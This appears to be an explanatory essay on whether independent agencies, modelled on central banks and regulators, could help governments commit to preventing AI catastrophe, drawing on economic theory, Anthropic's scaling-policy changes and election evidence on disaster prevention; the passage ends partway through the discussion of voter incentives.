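# Independent agencies as commitment devices against AI catastrophe

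## What the proposal is and what problem it addresses

An independent agency is a public body whose leaders politicians cannot freely dismiss or instruct. Many central banks and many regulators of energy, telecoms and competition have this status. Some lawyers, officials and campaigners want a similar body to make some decisions about advanced AI, because they think elected governments are badly placed to guard against a disaster that is unlikely in any one year.

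The proposal is meant for decisions like this one. A company has finished a model from which it expects to earn billions of dollars a year. Government testers estimate a one in 1,000 chance that within three years somebody will use the model to make a weapon that kills a million people. An election is five months away. Blocking the release would cost the company's investors money that same week and let the opposition accuse ministers of handing the market to a foreign rival. The block would save a thousand lives on average, but there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that nobody would have died without it, and nobody could tell whether it had prevented a disaster. If the risk is spread evenly over the three years, the chance of disaster before the election is about one in 7,200.

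The figures are invented, but American officials faced something similar in 2026. After the AI developer Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company switch it off, and the White House then pressured OpenAI in much the same way. The government has since lifted both restrictions, after what Lawfare, a site on law and national security, describes as informal negotiations. Whatever the merits of these decisions, officials whom the president could fire at will made and reversed them months before congressional elections.

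AI catastrophe here means mass harm from advanced AI, for example through loss of human control or an AI-assisted biological or cyber attack. Developers name much the same dangers. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, AI systems that improve themselves, and loss of control.

### Why prevention suits politicians badly

Electoral short-termism is the tendency of officials to give little weight to costs and benefits that fall after the next election. Even a minister who cares a great deal about the next decade has a reason to put winning that election first, because a minister who loses office can no longer set AI policy.

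Prevention does badly under this pressure. Its burdens come early and fall on people who notice them, while any benefits come late and are hard to see, because a successful policy looks the same as a danger that never existed. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 in later damage. Hurricanes recur, so voters can compare a town that prepared with one that did not, but nobody can make that comparison for an AI catastrophe. Elections could also encourage too much caution, since a frightened public might reward a government for blocking a safe model.

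Voters are only one obstacle to policies that impose burdens now and bring benefits later. In *Governing for the Long Term*, Jacobs (2011) describes three hurdles for such policies: electoral risk, which he traces to voters' scarce attention; the difficulty of predicting long-term effects; and the need for institutions that can carry the policy through. An independent agency addresses electoral risk most directly. It would help with prediction only if it hired people who forecast AI risks better than a ministry can, since independence from voters does not by itself improve forecasting.

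Even a far-sighted government can have trouble keeping its word. Suppose ministers announce that they will block any model that fails a safety test, and companies believe them and spend money on safety. If a valuable model then narrowly fails, the companies have already spent the money, and letting the model through looks better than enforcing the rule. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan to announce today is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. Companies that expect the government to back down will spend less on safety in the first place.

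The usual answer is a commitment device, an arrangement made now that makes a policy difficult or impossible to abandon later. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) opens with a children's story in which Frog and Toad try to stop eating cookies. Frog puts the cookies in a box, ties it with string and sets it on a high shelf, and at every stage Toad points out that they could still get at them. Each step makes eating the cookies harder but not impossible. An independent agency works similarly, because the legislature that created it can abolish it, but only by a public vote, which takes time and draws attention.

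Governments put decisions out of their own reach by delegating them to another body under a stated mandate. Interest rates are the standard case. Another Lawfare article points out that a president who controlled the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, could overstimulate the economy in every election cycle to generate good headlines and leave the damage for later. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, writing for the Cato Institute, stresses that the elected assembly still frames the central bank's mandate and can rewrite or withdraw it. In 1997 the economist Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, extended the argument beyond monetary policy in *Is Government Too Political?* According to Carola Binder's *Politicians or Technocrats* (2015), he thought Americans left too much to politicians and too little to experts, and suggested tax policy as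 something experts might decide.

Delegation is a stronger remedy than most other proposals. The Oxford Martin School's *Seeing the wood for the trees* lists constitutional clauses, commissioners for future generations, parliamentary committees on the future and foresight units. Most of these represent the interests of future generations but leave the decisions to politicians.

### Four kinds of body

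People who propose an AI body draw on four kinds of institution, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about another.

A central bank sets a short-term interest rate, changes it when it sees fit, and can later compare the result with published inflation figures. Central bank independence means freedom to do this without government instruction, usually under a legal mandate. The nearest AI counterpart would be a body that sets a danger threshold, such as the measured capability above which a developer must add safeguards, and moves it as evidence comes in. That body would have no measure comparable to inflation to guide its decisions.

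A regulator licenses and inspects, deciding case by case, and a company that loses can usually go to court. Utility regulators are often independent. In a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 87% of energy regulators and 84% of communications regulators were independent by law. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, calls for a US commission on AI in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026). He notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began as an independent agency, but the Environmental Protection Agency began as an executive one, under the president. A self-regulatory organisation is a private variant, funded by industry, that writes and enforces rules for its members under government supervision. American stockbrokers have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), and Claims Journal's *US Considers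 Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was weighing a similar body for AI.

A risk office ranks threats, warns ministries and plans responses, but somebody else decides whether to act. Its head may be a chief risk officer, who oversees all of an organisation's or government's risks and is separate from the people who run the risky activities. Many companies go further and use three lines of defence: the people who are responsible for a risk, the people who oversee it, and the people who audit both. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a design for a single national effort to build artificial general intelligence, comes close to this pattern. A team separate from the staff who manage the risk would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each development checkpoint, and internal auditors would examine how the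 project handles that risk. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows instead from the officials who monitor the financial system as a whole, and sketches an early-warning system for dangers that build up across several AI developers at once.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) contains a term sheet for a watchdog, a body that only advises and reports. The watchdog would collect answers to a set of questions about control over frontier AI (the most capable models). It would check whether each answer names a person, a date and a number, and whether anyone has ever used or independently tested the power to stop, then publish its verdicts with reasons. Politicians would risk little by accepting such a body or by ignoring it.

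### The parts of independence

Researchers who measure independence break it into parts that they can identify in a statute. The table lists seven of these parts, with the least and most independent arrangements for each. The budget arrangements come from the scale that Hanretty and Koop (2012) used for regulators in *Shall the law set them free?*, and the rest come from the scale that Cukierman and colleagues used for central banks.

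| Part | Question | Most independent | Least independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Who chooses the head? | The body's own board | One or two ministers |
| Term length | How long does the head serve? | More than eight years | Under four years, or as long as the appointer likes |
| Removal | Who can dismiss the head? | Nobody | The executive, unconditionally |
| Budget | Who pays, and who controls the money? | Industry pays fees; the body controls its budget | Government pays; ministers or legislators control the budget |
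| Mandate | What must the body pursue? | One main goal that prevails over others | Stated goals that leave out the main one (for a central bank, stable prices) |
| Freedom from instruction | Who makes the policy? | The body alone | The government alone |
| Override | Who has the last word in a dispute? | The body, on its legal goals | The executive, unconditionally |

A fixed term and protection from removal work only together, because a ten-year term means little if a minister can end it at any time. *A New Measure of Central Bank Independence* (Adrian, Khan and Menand, 2024) therefore counts a central bank's head as independent only where the law gives both a meaningful term and protection from removal at will. Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Institutional Arrangements* notes that regulators whom politicians can remove at will have reason to serve those politicians' short-term interests.

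The American form of this safeguard is for-cause protection, a rule that an official can be removed only for stated reasons, such as neglect of duty. In the United States, "independent agency" has usually meant one whose heads had this protection. The Supreme Court has recently rejected it for most agencies, with an exception for the Federal Reserve. Sunstein suggests that a president could still publicly promise to respect it for an AI commission, though no court would enforce the promise.

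A legislature can end an agency by cutting its funding, without removing its leaders. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give itself expert advice and defunded it in 1995, according to Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully*. Industry fees guard against this, but they make an agency's income depend on the companies it supervises. Hanretty and Koop found that the source of funds did little to distinguish legally independent agencies from dependent ones, with a weight of 0.13 compared with 1.52 for a ban on the agency's head holding other public posts. But those weights reflect which legal clauses tend to occur together, and the fate of the Office of Technology Assessment suggests that they understate the importance of control over funding.

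A narrow mandate binds the agency as well as the politicians, because outsiders can tell when the agency departs from it. Few governments set mandates that narrow. According to Cukierman and colleagues, only the central banks of West Germany and the Philippines had an unequivocal legal mandate for price stability in the 1980s.

An override is a formal, public procedure that lets elected politicians set aside an independent body's decision. In the invented case above, ministers with an override could still release the blocked model, but they would have to do so publicly and in their own names.

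### Independence on paper and in practice

An agency may be less independent in practice than its statute suggests. The governor of Argentina's central bank had a legal term of four years, but by tradition governors offered to resign whenever the government, or even just the finance minister, changed. Cukierman and colleagues found that between 1950 and 1989 its governors lasted about a year on average. Across their whole sample, the legal length of a governor's term, together with the decade, explained only about 7% of the variation in how often governors changed. The researchers argue that laws cannot foresee every dispute, and that the gaps are filled at best by tradition and at worst by power politics.

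Studies of regulators also find a loose link between legal and actual independence from politicians. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, compared the two in 16 European agencies and found a weak, statistically insignificant relationship. Germany's financial regulator had more independence than its statute suggested, and Sweden's had less.

Hanretty and Koop studied a larger sample of 87 agencies in 17 West European countries. They could not observe political pressure directly, so they tracked 321 agency heads and measured how often agencies changed heads and how often they did so within six months of a new government. The raw correlation between legal and actual independence was close to zero. A modest effect appeared once they controlled for the rule of law and for the number of parties or institutions able to block a decision. A typical increase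 in legal independence raised actual independence by about a quarter of its usual spread. The same step in the strength of the rule of law, roughly the gap between Spain and the United Kingdom, had more than twice the effect. Governments seldom sacked agency heads and far more often declined to reappoint them, as Portugal's government did with its competition chief after he clashed with ministers over former state utilities. A single long, non-renewable term would prevent governments from removing heads this way and would be easy to write into law.

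An AI safety agency would start at a disadvantage because it would resemble food safety, medicines and environmental regulators more than economic ones. In Gilardi's data, European governments have given the first group significantly less legal independence than utility regulators and, to a lesser extent, other economic regulators.

### What an AI body might decide

Most proposals would give the agency a few of the same powers, including testing models for dangerous abilities before release, or checking the developer's own tests, and requiring companies to report incidents. Sunstein would add civil penalties, the power to make rules, and emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats, but he is unsure about licences. The campaign group ControlAI wants licensing to cover models before, during and after development.

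Some of these powers need more insulation from elections than others. Incident reports may embarrass a company, but they do a minister little political harm. Both the case for independence and the worries about it are strongest for the decision described at the start, whether to refuse a licence or order a profitable model offline. Voters cannot dismiss the officials who would decide, and the industry might steer those officials toward its own interests, a problem known as regulatory capture. Independent bodies may also perform poorly on rare risks, whoever appoints their members and however long they serve.

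## Theories of why governments tie their own hands

The idea that a government can gain by giving up power comes largely from economics. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that officials who always choose the best policy for the moment often do not get the best result, even if they know exactly how the economy works and want only what the public wants. Kydland and Prescott shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics partly for this work.

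### Promises that stop being worth keeping

Suppose it would be best if nobody built on a certain flood plain, but once houses stand there, it makes sense to pay for dams and levees. If the government announced that it would never build levees and people believed it, they would stay away. But people can work out that the government will protect a town once it exists, so they build there, and the army's engineers then protect them. *Rules vs. Discretion*, the St. Louis Fed's retelling for general readers, has the government promise not to bail out flood victims instead. After a flood, helping the victims is the decent thing to do, and everybody knows this from earlier floods.

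Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, in every period, it is the best choice given what has already happened and given that officials will choose the same way later. A consistent policy is usually worse than the best plan, because people act today on their forecast of tomorrow's policy. By the time officials set that policy, those actions are in the past, so officials have no reason to consider how expectations of the policy shaped them. The consistent policy matches the best plan only if the forecast does not change what people do, or if the change does not affect anyone's welfare.

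Patents raise the same problem. Once someone has invented a drug, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but a government that did this would soon get fewer new inventions. The problem can arise without greedy politicians or a divided public. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that it arises even in a society of identical households.

The flood plain example has a fairly close counterpart in AI. Once hospitals, banks and power companies have reorganised their work around a model, withdrawing it would hurt them as well as the developer. A government that had promised to withdraw dangerous models would then be tempted to accept a patch instead.

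Kydland and Prescott's remedy for the flood plain is a law against building there, so that the government never has to keep a painful promise not to build levees. The AI equivalent would be to decide about a model before its release, when few people depend on it. Kydland and Prescott were arguing for rules, and neither this law nor patent law requires an independent agency, since a legislature can write the rule and courts can enforce it. The case for an agency rests on situations where nobody can write a good enough rule in advance, which is probably true of tests for AI models that do not exist yet.

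### What the inflation models show

Economists worked out the problem most fully for inflation. Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, gave the account that most later work on central banks builds on. A simplified version needs two equations:

y = yn + π − πe

loss = π² + λ(y − yn − k)²

Here π is inflation, πe is the inflation people expected, y is output and yn is its normal level. Output rises above normal only if inflation is higher than people expected, for instance because workers have already agreed their wages. The policymaker dislikes inflation but also wants output to be k points above normal, and λ is the weight on the output goal.

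With λ = 0.5 and k = 4, the loss is 0.5 × 4², or 8, if the policymaker promises zero inflation, everybody believes it and the policymaker keeps the promise. But once people expect zero, an inflation rate of 1.33% would raise output and cut the loss to about 5.3, so the promise is not believable. For any expected rate πe, the policymaker's best choice is π = λ(πe + k)/(1 + λ). Expectations settle only when people expect the rate the policymaker then chooses, which happens at π = λk, or 2%. Nobody is surprised at that rate, so output stays at its normal level. The country has 2% inflation with no extra output, and the loss is 12.

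Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed letting someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does set monetary policy. If this "conservative" central banker has λ = 0.1, the same reasoning gives inflation of only 0.4%.

The drawback appears when something unexpected hits the economy, such as a jump in oil prices. With a shock added to the output equation, the policymaker softens the fall in output by letting inflation rise λ/(1 + λ) points for each point of output lost to the shock. That is 0.33 points for a policymaker who shares the public's weights and 0.09 for the conservative one. The table shows the results for a shock of 3 points.

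| | Zero inflation, whatever happens | Policymaker with λ = 0.5 | Conservative banker with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average inflation | 0 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Average output above normal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra inflation after the shock | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Output still lost after the shock | 3 | 2 | 2.73 |
| Public's loss in a year without shocks | 8 | 12 | 8.16 |

With these figures, the public is better off with the conservative banker unless shocks are very large, with a standard deviation above about 6.6 points of output. Rogoff showed more generally that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation, so a government can appoint someone too tough. An AI regulator who cares far more about catastrophe than the public does would be too tough in the same way. If a pandemic began and an unlicensed model could speed up a vaccine, that regulator would be slow to make an exception.

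Later economists looked for remedies with fewer drawbacks. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* shows that a central bank that weighs inflation against output as the public does, but has a deliberately low inflation target, can remove the inflation bias without extra swings in output, provided that those swings do not persist from year to year. In the paper's example, a target of −2% produces zero inflation. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, found that a tough banker is still useful if wage setters learn something about a shock before they sign contracts and the government cannot write instructions for every case. Setting an inflation target or a similar one requires a quantity that everybody can measure.

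A policymaker might also keep promises to be believed next time. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, found that fear of losing a reputation can hold a policymaker to some rules, though generally not to the ideal one. The more heavily the policymaker discounts the future, the further the result is from that ideal. Reputation therefore does least to constrain a minister who is thinking mainly about the next election.

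### A short horizon is a different problem

Kydland and Prescott describe officials who consider every future effect of each decision and still do badly, a failure they say "is not due to myopia". Electoral short-termism is a different problem, which can arise even if the government breaks no promises and the public doesn't try to predict what it will do.

Suppose that prevention costs 10 now and cuts the annual chance of a loss of 200 from 1% to 0.5%. Ignoring discounting and the fact that a catastrophe may happen only once, it saves 1 a year on average. A politician who looks four years ahead expects to save 4 for a cost of 10 and refuses. An official with a 14-year term, the length of a full term on the Federal Reserve's board, expects to save 14 and accepts.

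If the same spending instead cuts the annual risk from 10% to 5%, it saves 10 a year and pays for itself within a year, so the four-year politician accepts it too.

If the measure always halves the risk, the politician accepts it once the annual risk is above 2.5%, and an official with a 14-year term accepts it once the risk is above about 0.7%, so the longer term changes the decision only between those figures. The figures depend on invented numbers, but for any cost and any two different horizons there would be a range where the two disagree.

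This matters for AI because many people who want an agency also believe the danger is a few years away. If ministers believed it too, elections would not stop them from acting, so a government that believes the danger is near and still does nothing must have some other reason. It may think prevention costs far more than 10, perhaps because a rival country would pull ahead. Or ministers may expect voters to blame them for the cost but not the disaster, so they do not feel the full loss of 200.

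The most likely reason, though, is that ministers do not believe the estimate. An agency could then help only by acting on its own estimate instead of theirs. This would transfer more power than correcting short-sightedness would, because the government would give up its judgement about the facts as well as its ability to ignore them.

The two problems also require different statutory clauses. A long term of office helps with a short horizon but not with time inconsistency, since a far-sighted official with λ = 0.5 still produces 2% inflation. A tough official or a narrow mandate reduces the inflation bias even if the term is short. A legislature that copies a central bank's statute gets both kinds of clause and may not need one of them.

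### Promises to investors and promises against successors

Political scientists extended the argument from central banks to regulators. In *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001), Giandomenico Majone distinguishes two reasons to delegate a decision. A minister who delegates to save time needs someone with similar views. But if the aim is to make a promise believable, the minister needs someone who will act differently than the minister would when the time comes. Majone compares this second arrangement to a trust, in which the trustee controls the property and has a duty to use it for a stated purpose. He argues that democratic governments particularly need trustees because everyone knows that a majority cannot bind the next one. An AI developer deciding whether to spend heavily on security over five years, for example, has to guess what a future government will require.

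Terry Moe argues in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that the politicians and interest groups who win today expect to lose later, so they build agencies that their opponents will find hard to redirect. They may accept detailed procedures and awkward structures that make the agency worse at its job, because these also make it harder for the next government to use. Opponents who have a say in the bill add more obstacles. Moe traced this through American agencies for consumer products, workplace safety and the environment.

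In Majone's account, a government creates an independent agency to bind itself, while in Moe's it does so to bind the opponents who may replace it. If Moe is right, a safety-minded majority that feared losing the next election might write this year's test thresholds into law, where they would soon be out of date. A majority that wanted fast AI development could likewise create a commission with a mandate for competitiveness and give its members 14-year terms.

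### Which jobs suit officials

*Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2007) offers a more precise guide to what a government should delegate. In its model, the result of a policy is the sum of the policymaker's ability and effort, and the public can see only the result. A politician needs to do just well enough to win re-election, while an official wants to look as able as possible to future employers and fellow professionals. The model leaves out any difference in honesty or foresight and compares only how much effort each incentive produces.

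Whether a job should go to an unelected official or a politician depends on how much people's ability to do it varies. When ability varies widely, a good result is strong evidence of talent, so an official works hard to produce one. A politician works less hard, because winning depends more on whether he happens to be talented. Difficult technical jobs therefore suit officials, and jobs that anybody could do with enough effort suit politicians.

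Dividing up money is a harder case. A politician dividing a sum among three voters will offer half to each of two and nothing to the third. Once he has bought a majority this way, he can also work less. Voters who do not know which group they will be in prefer an official, as long as somebody can instruct the official to be fair and trust the result. India has tried both arrangements, and a study by Stuti Khemani, cited by Alesina and Tabellini, found that a non-political commission distributed money among the states more in line with the stated aims of fairness than a commission of politicians did.

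*Bureaucrats or politicians? Part II* (2008) deals with jobs that involve several aims at once. It concludes that officials are preferable where time inconsistency or short-termism is a problem, or where vested interests have a lot at stake. Politicians are preferable where nobody is sure what the public wants and flexibility is valuable, where policies have to fit together, or where the losers need compensation.

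AI catastrophe policy has features from both lists. The work is technical, the companies have enormous sums at stake and the benefits come late, all of which favour officials. But the public has not settled how much risk it would accept for how much benefit, and the technology changes quickly. *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini 2005), an earlier draft, lists a rapidly changing environment among the reasons for leaving a job with politicians. AI safety policies can change within weeks: Anthropic completely rewrote its own in February 2026 and issued three more versions by 26 May. A legislature could not keep up with that pace, but a minister or an agency with power to make rules could, so the need for speed counts more against detailed statutes than against agencies.

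In *Why Do Politicians Delegate?* (2005), Alesina and Tabellini argue that politicians keep control of policies that attract campaign contributions, such as trade, and delegate risky ones, and that central banks often serve as scapegoats. If this is right, a government might create an AI agency mainly to shift the blame for a disaster, and then give it too little power to prevent one.

### How far the central bank analogy holds

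Independence suits central banks partly because their work has a target anyone can measure, quick feedback, one main instrument, and limited effects on who gets what. AI catastrophe policy only partly shares these features.

An AI agency would have no equivalent of the monthly inflation figures to aim at, and the obvious substitute is a dangerous capability that testers can measure. Anthropic tried this for two and a half years with a policy that set capability thresholds in advance and attached stricter safeguards to each. Anthropic (2026) reports that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous,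 and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

A company that evaluates itself also has a reason to interpret the results in its own favor. Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that under the old policy, crossing a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. A public agency would not face those consequences, which is a good argument for moving the measurement out of the company, even if the agency's tests were no better.

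The theory fits AI catastrophe worst on feedback. If the official with a 14-year term, who can cut the annual risk from 1% to 0.5%, does her job, the chance of a term without a catastrophe is about 93%. If she does nothing, it is about 87%. Nobody could tell from the outcome which she had done. Alesina and Tabellini point out that noisy results weaken effort from politicians and officials alike, and they don't see this as a reason to prefer politicians. But in their formulas, heavy noise weakens the official's incentive more. If the variance of the noise rises from 1 to 99 while the variance of ability stays at 1, the politician's incentive to work falls about sevenfold and the official's falls fiftyfold. The wish to look competent, which is supposed to keep an independent official honest, has almost no effect when results reveal so little about competence.

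Some smaller things can be checked quickly. Testers can find out within weeks whether they can get past a model's safeguards, and hired hackers can find out whether they can steal the model. An agency would probably become good at whatever the public could check in this way. Whether that reduced the chance of catastrophe would depend on how well the checks had been chosen.

A central bank can do most of its ordinary work with one interest rate. An AI agency would need testing, licensing, security rules and incident reports, and it still would not control part of the job. In a report cited by Anthropic, the research organisation RAND judged that securing a model against theft by the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. An agency that had to ask the intelligence services for help would be much less independent in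 practice than a central bank that can change its rate on its own.

Refusing a licence singles out one company and shifts its lost sales to particular competitors, whereas interest rates move money between borrowers and savers without targeting any company. On Alesina and Tabellini's reasoning, this makes delegation attractive to the public and unattractive to politicians, who like to keep such favours for themselves. The public's case for delegation also requires a written definition of fair treatment. A rule that every developer must pass the same test would be enough, but a rule to refuse the licence if the risks outweigh the benefits would leave the official free to favour some companies.

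The analogy with central banks therefore works much better for a narrow job than for a broad one. In Britain the government chooses the inflation target and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate needed to reach it. Under an AI law, elected politicians could likewise decide how strong the evidence of safety must be, and the agency could decide whether a given model meets that standard. If the mandate were simply to prevent AI catastrophe, officials would have to weigh lives against prosperity with no number to guide them and no result to judge them by.

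### A promise abandoned under competition

These theories all concern a government and its own public. AI developers also compete with one another, and a recent case shows how competition can weaken a promise.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. The rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which a careful developer that paused while others went ahead would lose its ability to do safety research and leave the developers with the weakest protections to set the pace. The company's announcement also cites ambiguous thresholds, an "anti-regulatory political climate" and requirements that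 a company could hardly meet alone. One executive told *TIME*, as reported in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, goes further in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He had never wanted responsible companies to slow down alone, and he thinks rigid commitments often bind companies to the wrong thing. He believes that protecting models against state-backed thieves within about two years would have required a pause of perhaps years, or something equally drastic. He also fears that if one company paused before anyone could show that the danger was high, the pause would look like a false alarm.

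Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Williams and Freund are more forgiving. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they point out that the old policy contained an escape clause, which the second version widened, that applied if a competitor pressed on without equivalent safeguards. They would rather a company admit its limits than retain a commitment it will not follow. But they also think that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that a pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else.

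This story involves some time inconsistency. The 2023 policy was meant partly to encourage other companies to adopt similar ones, and by early 2026 eleven had. The promise had already brought much of its benefit, while most of the burden of keeping it was still to come, which is when Kydland and Prescott would expect a temptation to break it. The company could also release itself from the promise, because its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and its board approves them after consulting a trust that Anthropic set up. But competition is enough to explain the decision, and a company with perfect self-control might have done the same.

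The fate of the policy fits the finding about reputation fairly well. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had and dropped the demanding promise. It can still restrain itself when the sacrifice is moderate. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model and called for guardrails on the whole industry (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei considers six weeks substantial, and writes that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

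A national agency could hold every American developer to the same rule on the same day, so that none lost ground to another by being careful. Losing ground this way is a large part of the problem Anthropic describes, and the company writes that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. But an American agency could not slow a Chinese company. It might delay new models by a few months without giving up the American lead, but if it did so for every generation, the lead would eventually disappear.

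### Binding one state among several

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, described another use for a delegate in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A negotiator can gain strength by sending an agent who has interests of his own, or whose instructions the other side can see he cannot change. An insurance company's threat to fight a claim in court, for example, is more believable than a driver's, because the company has a reputation to protect in all its other claims. An independent AI agency might similarly persuade a rival state that its own country would keep to an agreed pause, even when a minister would be tempted to cheat.

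Whether tying its own hands helps a government depends on what its rival wants. Suppose two states can each pause or race. If both pause, each gets 3; if both race, each gets 1; and a state that pauses alone gets 0. The answer then depends on what a state gets for racing alone.

If a state's payoff from racing while the other pauses is 2, because each state fears an accident more than it wants the lead, each prefers to pause as long as it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to pause. Mistrust is then the only obstacle to a joint pause, so an agency that makes one state's pause believable could lead the other to pause too.

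If racing alone is worth 4, the agency makes things worse. The rival now knows it can race without competition, so it races and gets 4 instead of the 3 it would get by pausing. The home state gets 0. Critics have this case in mind when they say that national regulation only slows one racer.

A conditional mandate could repair this. If the agency must enforce a pause for exactly as long as the rival verifiably pauses, the rival chooses between payoffs of 3 and 1, so it pauses. Anthropic's new policy contains a corporate version. If the company has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models have strong safety measures in place, it commits to delaying development as needed to match them. If it is clearly ahead, it commits to delaying as needed to contain catastrophic risk. It warns that it will often lack the information to know whether these conditions hold. States would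 find it even harder to check on each other, although they have intelligence services and could negotiate inspections.

A second weakness of the conditional mandate is that the rival must believe the agency will let the race resume if the rival cheats. Rogoff's remedy, appointing somebody who dislikes the danger more than the public does, makes this harder to believe, because such a person would be the least willing to give the order. A safety agency can make its country's promise not to cheat during a pause believable, but the threat to resume would have to come from somebody willing to carry it out. In most countries that means the elected government, which controls foreign policy anyway. Alesina and Tabellini noted in their 2005 draft that the ability to commit might be useful in foreign policy too, but that politicians always keep control of the general strategy.

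## Evidence from elections and surveys on whether voters punish prevention

The case for moving AI safety out of the reach of elections depends on the claim that a government that spends money to prevent a disaster does worse at the polls than one that waits. Political scientists have tested this mostly on floods, storms and epidemics. They have fairly good evidence that prevention wins few votes but much weaker evidence that it loses votes, and they disagree about what voters are thinking.

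### Five presidential elections

Healy and Malhotra found that voters reward relief spending but not preparedness spending. They studied the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in nearly every American county, comparing each county's total federal disaster spending in the three years before an election with the vote share of the president's party. Relief consisted mostly of payments to people who had already lost something, such as farmers with ruined crops. Preparedness included flood control, training for firefighters and plans for earthquakes.

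Counties differ in wealth, politics and weather, so Healy and Malhotra in effect compared each county with itself at other elections. They also controlled for nationwide swings, recent disaster damage and how the county had voted four years earlier.

When relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points in the county, or one extra vote for about every $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative, but too small to distinguish from zero. Federal budgets moved in the direction these incentives suggest. The government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief before the 1988 election, and about one cent before the 2004 election, excluding grants to fire departments that mostly concerned terrorism.

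A separate calculation produced the estimate that a dollar of preparedness saves about $15. A 1% rise in preparedness spending over two presidential terms, or about $6.7 million, was associated with 0.105% less disaster damage in the following term, or about $49.4 million. Each dollar therefore saved about $7.37 in one term. Adding the savings in later terms, after allowing for interest and for wear on levees and equipment, gives about $15. The published standard error is compatible with savings of roughly $3 to $27 per dollar, and even $3 would be a good return. The $15 is an average, and Healy and Malhotra expect further projects to save somewhat less than the ones the government chose first.

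They call voters myopic in an unusual sense, since voters did not favour relief paid just before an election over relief paid two years earlier. Voters also ignored preparedness projects that the government began and finished within a single term, when it was clear whose projects they were. Who received the money mattered more. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while relief that went to communities, for example to clear debris, won none. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals. The result may therefore depend more on whether people are paid directly than on timing, and an AI safety rule would not pay anyone directly.

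The comparison also provides little evidence about whether voters punish politicians for the cost of prevention. Taxpayers nationwide paid for each county's levees, so local voters got the protection and hardly noticed the bill. Delaying a popular AI model would be different, because its users and investors would know what they had lost.

### A trap for honest politicians

*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) explains how voters could punish prevention without being short-sighted or ignorant. In its formal model, voters don't know politicians' motives. Voters are certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish an incumbent who spent more. According to *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), the underlying worry is that politicians can easily misuse prevention money.

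An invented example, much simpler than the published model, shows the logic. Suppose 90 of every 100 politicians are honest and 10 are crooks. All of them value another term in office at 10. An honest politician gets satisfaction worth 4 from running a good prevention programme, and a crook can steal 12 from the same budget. Voters can see how much the government spends, but for years nobody will know whether the levees work.

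Now suppose that voters throw out anyone who spends heavily. An honest politician would lose 10 to gain 4, so she spends little. A crook would lose 10 to gain 12, so he spends heavily and leaves with the money. Voters can then correctly conclude that a heavy spender is a crook, and it makes sense to replace him with a newcomer, who has a 90% chance of being honest. It also makes sense to keep anyone who spends little, because only honest politicians do. As a result, 90% of incumbents win re-election and everybody knows that the levees are too low, even though no voter has made a mistake.

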